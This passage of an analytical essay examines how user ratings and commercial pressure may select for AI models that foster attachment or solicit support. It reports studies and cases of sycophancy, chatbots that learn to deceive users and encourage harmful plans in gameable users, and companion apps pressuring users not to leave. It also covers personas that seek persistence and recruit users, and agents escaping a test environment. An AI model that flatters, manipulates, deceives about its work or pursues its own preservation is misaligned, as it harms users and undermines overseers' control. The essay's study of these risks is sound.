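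The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April, and users complained immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

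This looks like a success for human control. OpenAI noticed the problem within days and withdrew the update, and its most vocal users wanted the new version gone. The company also promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's personality block a release even if A/B test results were good.

Less reassuringly, OpenAI restored a March update called GG, although Altman had said that the last couple of updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go further back because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. So the company removed the obviously flattering version and made a milder one the default again for hundreds of millions of people. The remaining flattery had become harder to remove because it came with abilities that OpenAI wanted to keep.

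The commercial pressure continued after OpenAI's next correction, the release in August 2025 of GPT-5, which was less validating and better at recognising users in distress. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend, and Fortune later described how fans had saved GPT-4o from its first planned withdrawal. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

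None of these decisions required GPT-4o to want anything. But people made them, and OpenAI's managers made some of them knowing about the risks. The case is good evidence of pressure towards attachment, but weaker evidence that people couldn't have resisted that pressure.

### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model

Users noticed HH because its flattery was so crude. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examined what subtler warmth does over time, using two randomised trials with 3,534 UK adults in total. In one, 2,028 people were asked to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

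The researchers varied how *relationship-seeking* the model was, meaning how far it presented itself as personal and invested in the user. A relationship-seeking model jokes, simulates emotion, claims to have had personal experiences and gradually reveals more about itself. They controlled this with a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity as it processes text. They trained the vector on thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding in each pair, so that adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the other more likely.

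The researchers applied the vector to Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, at five strengths from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 as the model's normal manner. If they had set the model's manner with a written instruction instead, participants could have asked the model to drop it. In simulated attempts to do this, the steered model barely changed, while models following written instructions moved about four points on a ten-point scale. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their personal lives or UK policy, and gave some of the models a memory of earlier conversations.

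At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead had fallen to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. They never rated the warm versions as significantly more helpful.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that their conversations were over, a measure the researchers call *separation distress*. It averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose over the month in every group, but faster with warmer models, even as people felt less understood by the AI. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The rise is therefore weak evidence that dependence grows steadily, but it is quite relevant to what happens when a company announces a model's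 retirement.

Kirk and colleagues also found that about 23 per cent of participants came to like their model less but miss it more. They estimated that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The estimate rose to one in 11 when they compared people who discussed their personal lives with a relationship-seeking version and people who discussed policy with a colder one.

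After four weeks, participants with relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. They were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious, though most participants still doubted it. Neither effect appeared after a single session. Believing that AI systems can suffer could give people a reason to oppose switching one off. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

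Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a strength of +0.5, and people seemed put off by the model at +1, the warmest setting. Selection for appeal should therefore stop well short of endlessly affectionate models. But because engagement and attachment peaked at the same setting, a company that selected only for engagement would also end up close to the peak for attachment.

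This may help explain the events of April 2025, when users rejected HH and the milder GG stayed. Sycophancy and relationship-seeking are different traits, but they were correlated in these models. As the researchers raised the vector's strength from −1.5 to +1.5 in separate tests, sycophancy scores rose from 37 to 89 per cent.

Models on the market have been moving towards the peak. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the replies of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale, and the scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at a strength of 0.28. The models came from many developers, which fits the claim that developers across the industry face the same pressure.

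The rise was too fast for selection between finished models to explain easily. In the two-model example above, selection would raise average warmth by only about 0.1 points a year, even with two cycles a year. Most of the increase probably happened within each company's line of models, through training and decisions about tone. Some of it was deliberate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's tone team had helped turn ChatGPT from a "prudent robot" into a warm, empathetic friend. Nobody has worked out how much of the trend companies intended and how much came from training on users' ratings.

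### Why short-term ratings select for attachment

Companies usually collect ratings after a single answer or conversation, when relationship-seeking is most appealing. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, ratings would have led a company to prefer the warm versions both on the first day and after four weeks, but the warm versions' advantage was nearly three times as large on the first day.

Early ratings also don't capture attachment that forms later. A user who clicks thumbs up on the first day doesn't know how they will feel about losing the model a month later. Training on such ratings can therefore produce attachment that no user asked for and no engineer rewarded.

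Longer tests might not solve this if the company counts return visits. Someone who misses a model may return to it even if they enjoy it less than they used to. The trial doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers paid people to come back. They also didn't ask anyone to spend money on the model or campaign for it, so we don't know how many attached users become supporters.

### What users reward in real conversations

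In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a related problem in ordinary use. They used the chatbot Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study assessed *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation gives a user false beliefs, replaces the user's own moral judgement, or takes over decisions that should reflect the user's values. This concerns people's control over their own lives, not their ability to withdraw an AI system.

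Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's view of reality, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (around 8 per cent) than in those about software development (below 1 per cent).

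In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds. Where there were signs that harm had already happened, ratings varied with the type of harm. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still scored above average, but those in which users had acted against their own values, or accepted moral judgements that weren't really theirs, scored well below it. Users often expressed regret in those lower-rated conversations. So users can rate a conversation down when they recognise the harm, but they may rate it up when they don't notice it.

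The ratings don't prove that users liked the disempowerment itself. Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the same people would have rated a different answer, and people who leave ratings may not be typical.

They also tested whether Anthropic's training would pass these preferences on to the model. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a *preference model* to choose among them. A preference model is trained to predict which answers people would prefer, and developers use it as a reward signal. This one had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing by its scores did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

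This counts against the selection argument, because it suggests that developers can filter out some of what raw ratings would reward. But the preference model didn't discourage disempowering answers either, so developers would have to target them separately.

The conversations also include people who look like potential supporters. Some users had romantic relationships with Claude, with anniversaries and a shared history, and kept its persona going themselves by using "memory files" to preserve its identity between sessions. Most people who showed moderate or severe attachment were attached to the AI system itself rather than to a character they had invented.

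### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the much broader argument that people could lose control without any AI system seeking power. They say economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to work, spend, pay taxes and pass on ideas. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Companies and officials who insist on keeping humans involved will lose ground to those who don't.

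Companionship is one of these roles. Most people can't get unlimited affection, patience and understanding from other people, but AI systems can supply them cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to encourage adoption before society has learned to deal with the risks, as happened with social media. Companies already use A/B testing to make online content more addictive, and AI could find people's psychological weaknesses faster. As more of social life runs through AI, opting out will also become harder.

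The argument about culture comes closest to describing attachment-based selection. Harmful ideas have always been able to spread, but only through people, and communities that adopted ruinous ideas tended to lose out to their rivals. AI systems that can create and pass on culture themselves would weaken this limit on harmful ideas.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, much as the "seeds" that Lopez found on Reddit do. Sydney spread because it was memorable, and Microsoft could not have stopped that by correcting Bing.

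*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the main published reply, criticises the argument for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. New laws, an economic crisis or a technical obstacle could interrupt this process and give institutions time to adapt.

This objection is stronger against the prediction about civilisation as a whole than against the claim about attachment. Kirk and colleagues produced their effects with a model from 2024, so companies could go on selecting for attachment even if AI stopped improving. But if progress did stop, people would still run the companies and governments that decide whether to withdraw a model, even if attached users made withdrawing it unpopular.

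An AI system that gains supporters through attachment also still depends on its users, so part of the old limit remains. A chatbot that ruined its users' lives would eventually lose them or provoke regulators, as the lawsuits against OpenAI over users' deaths suggest. The limit protects much less against a model like the warmer versions of Llama, which left people wanting more AI companionship without measurably improving or damaging their health.

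## The case that people still choose which systems survive

People made every important decision about OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) argue that human choices like these make AI development a poor match for evolution in the wild. They accept that AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection, but reject Hendrycks's conclusion that selection will make AI selfish, because people breed AI systems much as they breed dogs. If they are right, neither pathway is much of a threat, since people can stop developing a model that makes users too attached or one that recruits supporters.

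### Degrees of natural selection

The three conditions are only a minimum, and processes that meet them can differ enormously. Boudry and Friederich compare such processes using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian spaces*, which are like graphs in which each axis measures one feature of an evolving population. One axis might measure how faithfully parents pass on their traits, and another how far success depends on an individual's own traits instead of luck. The classic examples of natural selection sit together in one corner, with doubtful ones further away. Empires are a doubtful case because strong ones outgrow weak ones but don't have offspring. Most computer viruses are also doubtful because they copy themselves but never mutate.

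AI development is some way from typical natural selection. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so AI systems don't descend in separate lines, and engineers often replace a whole design instead of changing it slightly. Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to a third difference, which is that people direct the changes. Engineers have some idea what a change will do before they make it, and people then decide which results to keep. Even if the changes were random, the people choosing among them would determine which traits spread.

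Blind selection tends to produce selfishness because a drive to survive and gather resources helps almost any organism leave more offspring. When a person with foresight does the choosing, that drive helps only if the person wants it. So the more people with foresight control selection, the less reason we have to expect selfish traits. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks misses this by switching definitions. He uses the minimal conditions for natural selection to establish that AI systems undergo it, then predicts traits that only blind selection tends to produce.

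This is a good reply to Hendrycks on selfishness, but selection through user attachment needs only a trait that users like. Some differences from biology also matter less here. If a company copies the warm manner of a rival's chatbot, warmth spreads even though neither model descends from the other.

### Breeding with and without a plan

Many breeds of dog are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or didn't let them breed. This breeding met the three conditions for natural selection but produced the opposite of selfishness. People have also bred fighting dogs for aggression, so the outcome depends on what the breeder wants. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, and an army that selects AI weapons for lethality has domesticated them too.

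Their test for domestication is whether people control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. GPT-4 clearly meets the test, because it did nothing to bring about GPT-5.

Boudry (2025) notes in *The Selfish Machine* that thousands of years of domestication haven't removed the survival instinct of cattle and pigs, which still fight when people try to slaughter them. Boudry wants AI developers to build systems with no such instinct at all, which would never resist shutdown. Such a system would have no reason to solicit support for its own survival, but its users could still refuse to give it up.

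Darwin distinguished two ways of breeding. In *methodical selection*, the breeder picks parents to produce a result he has in mind, as when a shepherd mates two calm dogs to get calm puppies. In *unconscious selection*, people keep and breed the animals they like best, without meaning to change the breed. If families always keep the puppy with the saddest eyes, then after enough generations most of the dogs in the village may have sad eyes.

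AI companies select models methodically when they test them for dangerous abilities and hold back the ones that fail. But much of the selection for attachment is unconscious. A user gives a warm answer a thumbs up because they enjoyed it, without intending to make the next model harder to retire.

Boudry and Friederich don't think commercial competition does much to weaken people's control over which AI systems survive. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become far safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. If customers want safe AI, companies that sell unsafe AI should suffer in the same way.

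But someone who has grown attached to a chatbot may not have noticed anything that looks like a failure, whereas everyone can recognise a plane crash. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that customers push companies towards safety much more when they can see the damage.

### Many breeders

*Evolvable AI*, published in the journal PNAS in April 2026 by evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and AI researcher Steels, challenged this view. The paper distinguishes *breeder scenarios*, which amount to domestication, from *ecosystem scenarios*, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

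Software already provides examples of both, which Boudry discusses in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a response to the paper. In Tierra, a digital ecosystem, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and parasites have evolved without anyone selecting for them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents rewrite their own code, and the ones that do well on coding tests produce more offspring. Müller and colleagues think this system is edging towards an ecosystem, but Boudry considers it ordinary breeding because people chose the tests.

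Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich assume someone centrally controls copying. Open-weight models are easy to copy and modify, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry replies that selection by many people still counts as breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds through countless separate, often unconscious decisions. Boudry adds that people with different tastes will breed AI in different directions, which makes it less likely that one dangerous type will take over.

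That last point is less convincing for attachment. Dog breeds differ hugely in size and shape, but most are friendly because owners nearly everywhere wanted friendly dogs. Something similar seems to be happening with chatbots, since Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking has risen across the industry.

Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeding animals is a good guide to breeding AI. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, people bred animals for traits that didn't affect human control over the animals' reproduction. But people are breeding AI for intelligence, which could make it better at deceiving them and escaping control. Boudry answers that decades of development have made chess computers far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control.

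Chess computers are a fairly easy case because they only play chess. A model that can write, plan and operate a computer has many more ways to resist correction if it ever has a goal that gives it a reason to. But Boudry is right that being more capable doesn't by itself give a model such a goal.

Attachment fits the objection better than intelligence does. People are reluctant to withdraw something they are fond of, so attachment can make even a simple system with no goals harder to control directly. Boudry mentions sycophancy as a sign of how far companies have gone in breeding obedient, cooperative AI. But flattery can also make users attached to a model, so a very obedient model may still be very hard to retire.

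### When nobody knows what they are selecting for

Even if a company selects for docility, the platforms and people who use its models later may select for other traits. Müller and colleagues mention engagement, virality and the ability to get past filters. Boudry accepts that this could do harm but compares the results to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as appealing and addictive as possible. The harm therefore came from the companies' pursuit of profit, not from blind evolution.

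Boudry also sees no point in calling such products "selfish". Saying that people like fluffy dogs is simpler than saying that poodle genes manipulate people into copying them by making poodles fluffy. Müller and colleagues are less sure who is in charge in such cases, and ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more THC, the compound that makes users high.

The cigarette comparison works well for a company that knowingly makes its chatbot addictive, but less well when attachment is a side effect. In a breeder scenario, people both control reproduction and set the criteria for success, but a company can do one without the other. OpenAI controlled which versions of GPT-4o it released, yet there is no sign that anyone there set out to create a model that thousands of people would campaign to save.

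It is hard to tell from Boudry and Friederich's own work whether this is breeding or blind selection. Boudry counts medieval farmers as breeders even when their choices were unconscious. But in their joint paper, Boudry and Friederich regard cultural selection as relatively blind when people copy songs, beliefs or habits from one another without much thought. They list addictions among the ways ideas that spread like this can work against people's interests.

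Whether people still choose which AI systems survive probably depends on what the people choosing know, and that can change. Until somebody at OpenAI noticed how much the HH version of GPT-4o flattered its users, the company was selecting for flattery unconsciously. Once the tone team had objected, releasing HH was much closer to a deliberate choice. People also help personas spread by sharing "seeds" on Reddit, but no company or owner controls where those personas go next.

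Describing the selection of AI systems as breeding makes it easier to hold someone responsible. A company that trains and releases models can be held accountable for the traits it selects, including any it missed but should have noticed. If selection is blind, nobody chose the result, though people may still be at fault for letting the process continue.

However, being responsible for a result doesn't mean controlling it. Breeders have often produced bad results because they didn't understand what they were changing. Boudry and Friederich cite potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. A farmer can throw away poisonous potatoes without anyone objecting. If a company accidentally creates a system that users become attached to, the mistake is harder to correct because the company needs those users' cooperation.

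Suppose a company would lose 1 per cent of its subscribers if it retired a model today, but after several years of unconscious selection, it would lose 15 per cent if it retired the model's successor. If the company then keeps a model it wants to retire because it would lose too many subscribers, it no longer has practical control. Likewise, people have controlled every step of cigarette production for more than a century, yet addiction still makes cigarettes very hard to take off the market.

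### When breeding ends

Domestication would end if AI systems began to reproduce without human supervision, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral". They agree with Hendrycks that this could be dangerous. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, and broke into other computers to do so. They say this behavior isn't yet a result of evolution but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually.

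A commenter on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* thinks the boundary has already collapsed. The commenter cites the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents built on OpenAI models that had broken out of a test environment. The attack was a serious failure of control, but it doesn't show that the agents had become a feral population. Such a population would have to keep reproducing and pass on its traits without people deciding which versions survived.

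Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to be able to measure when a system is approaching that point. They would check whether it can copy itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist, and whether it can vary them. They would also check what selects among the variants, such as engagement or market performance, and whether the system can act through browsers or cloud computing.

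An ordinary companion chatbot might keep memories and face strong selection for engagement without being able to copy itself, so a regulator who looked only for self-replication could approve a model that its developer was unconsciously selecting for user attachment. Rana and Singh also want developers of powerful agents to keep records of each system's lineage, including the reward models that shaped it. Such records could help a chatbot company find out which change had made its users more attached, and the company could then no longer claim that it was selecting unconsciously.

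### Retraining a system that recruits supporters

The domestication view is more reassuring about solicitation. Müller and colleagues warn that models can already deceive people, which makes it harder to tell which ones are safe to keep. Boudry replies that developers retrain models when they notice deception, so a deceptive model is less likely to pass on its behaviour. Likewise, a developer that notices a model asking its users to lobby for it will probably train the habit out before releasing a successor.

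Developers wouldn't have to catch every case. Suppose that soliciting support earns a line of models 10 per cent more computing power in each cycle of training and release. Suppose also that developers catch a fraction *c* of the soliciting models in each cycle and train the habit out of them. Compared with models that never solicit, the soliciting group grows by a factor of

1.1 × (1 − *c*)

per cycle. It shrinks in relative terms if *c* is greater than 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9 per cent, so catching one in ten would be enough. If soliciting earned 50 per cent more computing power, developers would have to catch more than a third. The calculation assumes that all soliciting models are equally easy to catch, although in practice retraining may spare the ones that hide it best.

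The corresponding fraction is probably much smaller for attachment, because a company that benefits from attached users may see nothing to correct.

It is uncertain how often developers would catch a model soliciting support. Müller and colleagues point out that people can test complex AI systems only by observing their outward behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. If a model solicited support in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations would miss it about 90 per cent of the time. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, the same model would solicit support about 1,000 times daily.

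Boudry replies that breeders have always worked from outward traits, since people bred dogs for millennia without knowing genetics. That is true, but people usually find out when a dog bites. They would probably also notice 1,000 appeals to users a day, because users would post some of them online. An appeal to a single engineer inside the company would be much easier to miss.

Boudry has a deeper reason for doubting that AI systems will learn to deceive people for their own benefit. Once a company has released a language model, Boudry argues, whether the model deceives anyone has no effect on its future copies. Deceptive markings on a moth's wings, by contrast, help the moth's genes spread. Boudry's argument may hold for most of the falsehoods a chatbot produces, but not for a plea to be preserved. If the plea works, the company keeps the model longer and may build the next one to resemble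 it.

Boudry and Friederich also consider a selfish system that understands how people select AI and pretends to be docile. They reply that such a system would have to be selfish already, so its pretence can't explain how selection made it selfish. This reply doesn't rule out solicitation, because a system could get the goal of winning supporters from its training or from a person who wanted it to have that goal. Domestication protects people from such a system only if they discover what it is doing while they are still willing and able to retrain it.

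## The case that one pathway grows out of the other

A chatbot can learn to ask for support from training that nobody designed to teach this. If training favors habits that users approve of, it may favor working out who is easily swayed and telling them what they want to hear. Selection would then produce behavior that works like solicitation. An AI system that did aim to survive could also turn to people who were already fond of it for other reasons. On this view, asking which pathway is the greater threat is a mistake, because selection can give a strategic system both methods of persuasion and users who are already attached to it.

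### Learning which users to manipulate

In the main experiment behind this view, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what would happen if a company trained a chatbot directly on its users' thumbs up and thumbs down (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that was small even in 2024 and that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The chatbot talked to simulated users, whose ratings usually came from another copy of the same model. The researchers trained the chatbot towards replies that earned a thumbs up and away from those that earned a thumbs down. They then let the new version talk to more users, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

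Some users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to give a thumbs down when the chatbot told them about the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. Other users told the chatbot, as they might tell a therapist, that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. They rewarded encouragement, and within a few cycles the chatbot was encouraging them.

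Most real people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging harmful plans. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy conversations with users of whom only some were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Each conversation began with background hinting that gameable users were gullible or dependent and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the background didn't describe the gameable users as gullible.

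Training can favour manipulating gameable users even when they are only 2 per cent of all users. Suppose a manipulative reply gains one point of reward with a gameable user and loses one point with anybody else. A chatbot that manipulates everyone gains an average of 0.02 points per conversation and loses 0.98, while one that manipulates only the gameable users gains 0.02 and loses nothing. Training therefore favours selective manipulation however small the minority is. A chatbot that sometimes misjudges people still gains reward overall as long as it is more than 49 times (0.98/0.02) as likely to manipulate a gameable user as anyone else. The background text made that accuracy fairly easy to reach. It would be much harder for a chatbot that had seen only a few messages from a stranger, but perhaps not for one that remembered months of conversation.

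This behaviour has one of the three marks of solicitation, because the chatbot distinguished between people and fitted its replies to them. It lacks the other two, because the chatbot replied only once in the therapy conversations, so it couldn't try again if an appeal failed, and it had learned to win approval rather than to keep itself running. But this kind of training uses approval to select which habits the next version keeps, so a habit of winning approval can persist much as it would if the chatbot wanted to survive.

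When Williams and colleagues had a trained version of the chatbot reason before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. It quite often proposed manipulating people for their own benefit, and only rarely gave an openly harmful motive. Its written reasoning also revealed no plan to gain power over anyone. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply.

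They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. But all their users were simulated, and some were unrealistic. Extending conversations to as many as ten turns didn't make the behaviour noticeably worse, apparently because the training became unstable. For evidence involving real people, they cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead their raters.

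Later evidence from real products is mixed. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users in general, not just a vulnerable few. The ratings Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that some real feedback can be gamed. But Anthropic's preference model didn't make disempowering answers much more common, so a company that uses people's judgements without training on raw ratings won't necessarily get the result Williams and colleagues found.

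### When users say goodbye

Companion apps, which offer conversation with an AI friend or partner, already make appeals that sound like a machine pleading for itself. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) held 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps and ended each conversation with a goodbye. Five apps sometimes responded with emotional pressure: PolyBuzz after 59 per cent of goodbyes, Talkie after 57 per cent, Replika after 31 per cent, Character.ai after 26.5 per cent and Chai after 13.5 per cent. Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did.

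De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye and then leave whenever they liked. The chatbot answered the goodbye either politely or with one of five kinds of pressure taken from the apps. All five kept people talking longer. The most effective was a hook, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", after which people sent an average of 3.6 more messages.

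De Freitas and colleagues report that engagement increased by up to 14 times, but from a very low baseline, since people who got a polite goodbye sent only 0.23 further messages on average. With the hook, people stayed for about 98 seconds instead of 16. They stayed out of curiosity rather than because they expected to enjoy it. Some of the extra replies to the more forceful messages came from anger. In the continued conversations that the researchers examined, three-quarters of people said again that they wanted to leave.

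De Freitas and colleagues suspect that companies build in these tactics because they earn more from subscriptions, purchases and advertising when people stay. The pressure appeared after only four exchanges, which suggests that it is part of the apps' normal behavior. The example of Flourish, an app run by a public benefit corporation, also supports this explanation, although a single app can't establish it.

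However, the company may not have intended the clinginess. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and Character.ai advertises characters that its users create. Someone who wrote a jealous boyfriend may simply have wanted him to be jealous. Some replies described the character grabbing the user's arm, which reads more like romantic fiction than a plan to retain customers. A model could also have learned clinginess from ratings or from stories in its training data, without anyone intending it.

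There is less reason to think the model itself aimed to keep users from leaving. The researchers recorded one reply to each goodbye, so the audit can't show whether any of the apps would have changed tactics if a user insisted on leaving. Even if the company didn't have this aim at first, the company adopts it if managers discover that clingy replies lengthen sessions and decide to keep them.

Selection might then make the appeals less obvious. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 people how they would react to each message from an imaginary app. The plea "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" raised their intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale. The hook about one more thing didn't raise it, and had been nearly four times as good at getting people to send more messages. A company that kept whatever held users'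 attention without driving them away would tend to keep the hook and drop the plea, which is much closer to what people imagine when they worry about an AI system asking to be saved.

### The Spiral Personas

In 2025 some chatbots went beyond keeping users in conversation and encouraged them to spread the word. They did this while playing characters that talked about spirals, recursion and their own awakening, which Lopez named "Spiral Personas" in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), Lopez estimated that there were about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, though the number is uncertain.

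The timing points to changes in GPT-4o. The model had been available since May 2024, but Lopez found almost no such personas before January 2025, a few over the next few months, and then a surge at the start of April. The notoriously sycophantic update of late April came too late to have started the surge. Lopez suspects an update of 27 March, and thinks the memory of past chats that ChatGPT gained on 10 April may have contributed. About a year later, Pollak's *Spiralware* also connects the personas with a memory update and GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the late April update and restored a March version. If that version is the update Lopez suspects, the rollback left the probable cause in place.

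Cases tended to follow a pattern. A user would report that their chatbot had woken up, then introduce it on Reddit, often with a long manifesto written by the chatbot. Soon the chatbot was writing most of the user's posts. The pair would then start a project, such as sharing "seed" prompts, saving the persona in a "spore" file, or founding a forum. Many wrote manifestos with the stated aim of getting their ideas into the training data of future models. When a persona moved to another company's model, the chatbot itself had often suggested the move. TechRepublic reports that about 30 per cent of the personas tracked by the organisation CivAI went on to organise a project.

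Campaigning for AI rights was another common project, and the one Lopez minded least. These personas mostly made their case openly, and their users tended to sympathise already. Their requests fit the idea of soliciting support, but showing that the personas had a goal is much harder. In CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, one persona wrote that it manipulated its user and that there is "no master plan", only an impulse to persist. Chatbots can easily generate both confessions and manifestos, so this text is weak evidence of what caused the persona's behaviour.

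According to TechRepublic, Lopez induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Its training data ended in August 2024, months before the personas became common, so it can't have learned to do this from their posts. Many models seem able to play such a character, but Lopez found that GPT-4o was almost alone in doing so without a prompt designed to bring it out. This fits the idea that training for users' approval made GPT-4o more likely to become a character that recruits people, but nobody has traced the personas to a particular reward signal.

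The evidence also comes mostly from public posts. Lopez's search was far more likely to find people whose chatbots urged them to post than people whose chatbots didn't, so Lopez couldn't tell from it how common recruiting is among personas. Few full transcripts are available, so it is often impossible to tell whether the user or the chatbot first mentioned awakening or rights. Some users had begun with a seed they found online. Lopez noticed that personas opposed to Spiralism seemed to be mirroring their users, and some of those promoting it may have been too.

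### How the route of spread could affect harm

*Persona Parasitology* treats the pattern of text as the thing that spreads, so we can think about these cases without settling what any persona wants. People might copy a persona because it is sincere. The essay also suggests that patterns could spread more successfully if their personas appear to suffer, or really do suffer. A user who investigated such a persona and found no deceit could still be helping to spread a harmful pattern.

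In biology, how much a parasite harms its host depends partly on how it reaches the next one. An AI persona that relies on a long private relationship needs a user who keeps coming back, so selection should favour personas that don't ruin their users' lives. A persona that spreads because people promote it on Reddit can do more damage, because the user only has to function for long enough to post. One that spreads through training data can harm the user badly once the text carrying it is online. If chatbots pass a persona directly to one another, nothing about the route limits the harm to people.

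The mildest personas may be the hardest for a company to withdraw, because their users stay healthy, remain attached for years and have no complaints. A persona that causes a public breakdown gains attention but gives the company a reason to act. *Persona Parasitology* predicts that both kinds will persist while those in between become rarer, though its author is particularly unsure about this.

The essay also makes testable predictions. Personas should keep the traits that help them spread, such as seeking continuity and campaigning for AI rights, while the spirals and alchemical symbols drift or disappear. If companies suppress the personas, subtler ones should replace them within months. Most importantly, distinct strains should develop for different routes and different kinds of people. According to the essay, if the phenomenon still looks similarly uniform in late 2026, that would be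 evidence against strong selection. It would also count against the parasite comparison if individual personas commonly used several routes at once.

### What had happened by late 2026

The personas became less visible. TechRepublic, citing The Verge, reported in August 2026 that posts about Spiralism had dropped sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February. Lopez said about half of the accounts in the original search were still active and devoted to the subject, and that newer models could still behave this way under some conditions. That count is undated in the article, so it may predate GPT-4o's retirement.

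It is hard to say whether the personas have divided into strains. Articles from August and September 2026 still describe much the same mixture of consciousness, AI rights, the Spiral and a duty to spread the message, which suggests that the personas have not specialised. But the articles draw heavily on cases from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of older and newer personas by route or audience. Lopez also found that the same user and persona often combined several kinds of project. Such mixing would count against the parasite comparison, although Lopez observed it before specialised strains had much time to develop.

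Spiralism may also have spread too little for a fair test. Drawing on The Verge's report, Brinsa (2026) writes in *A Religion With No Church* that many Spiralist accounts attracted little or no engagement. *Persona Parasitology* had warned that strains would take longer to appear if the phenomenon stayed small.

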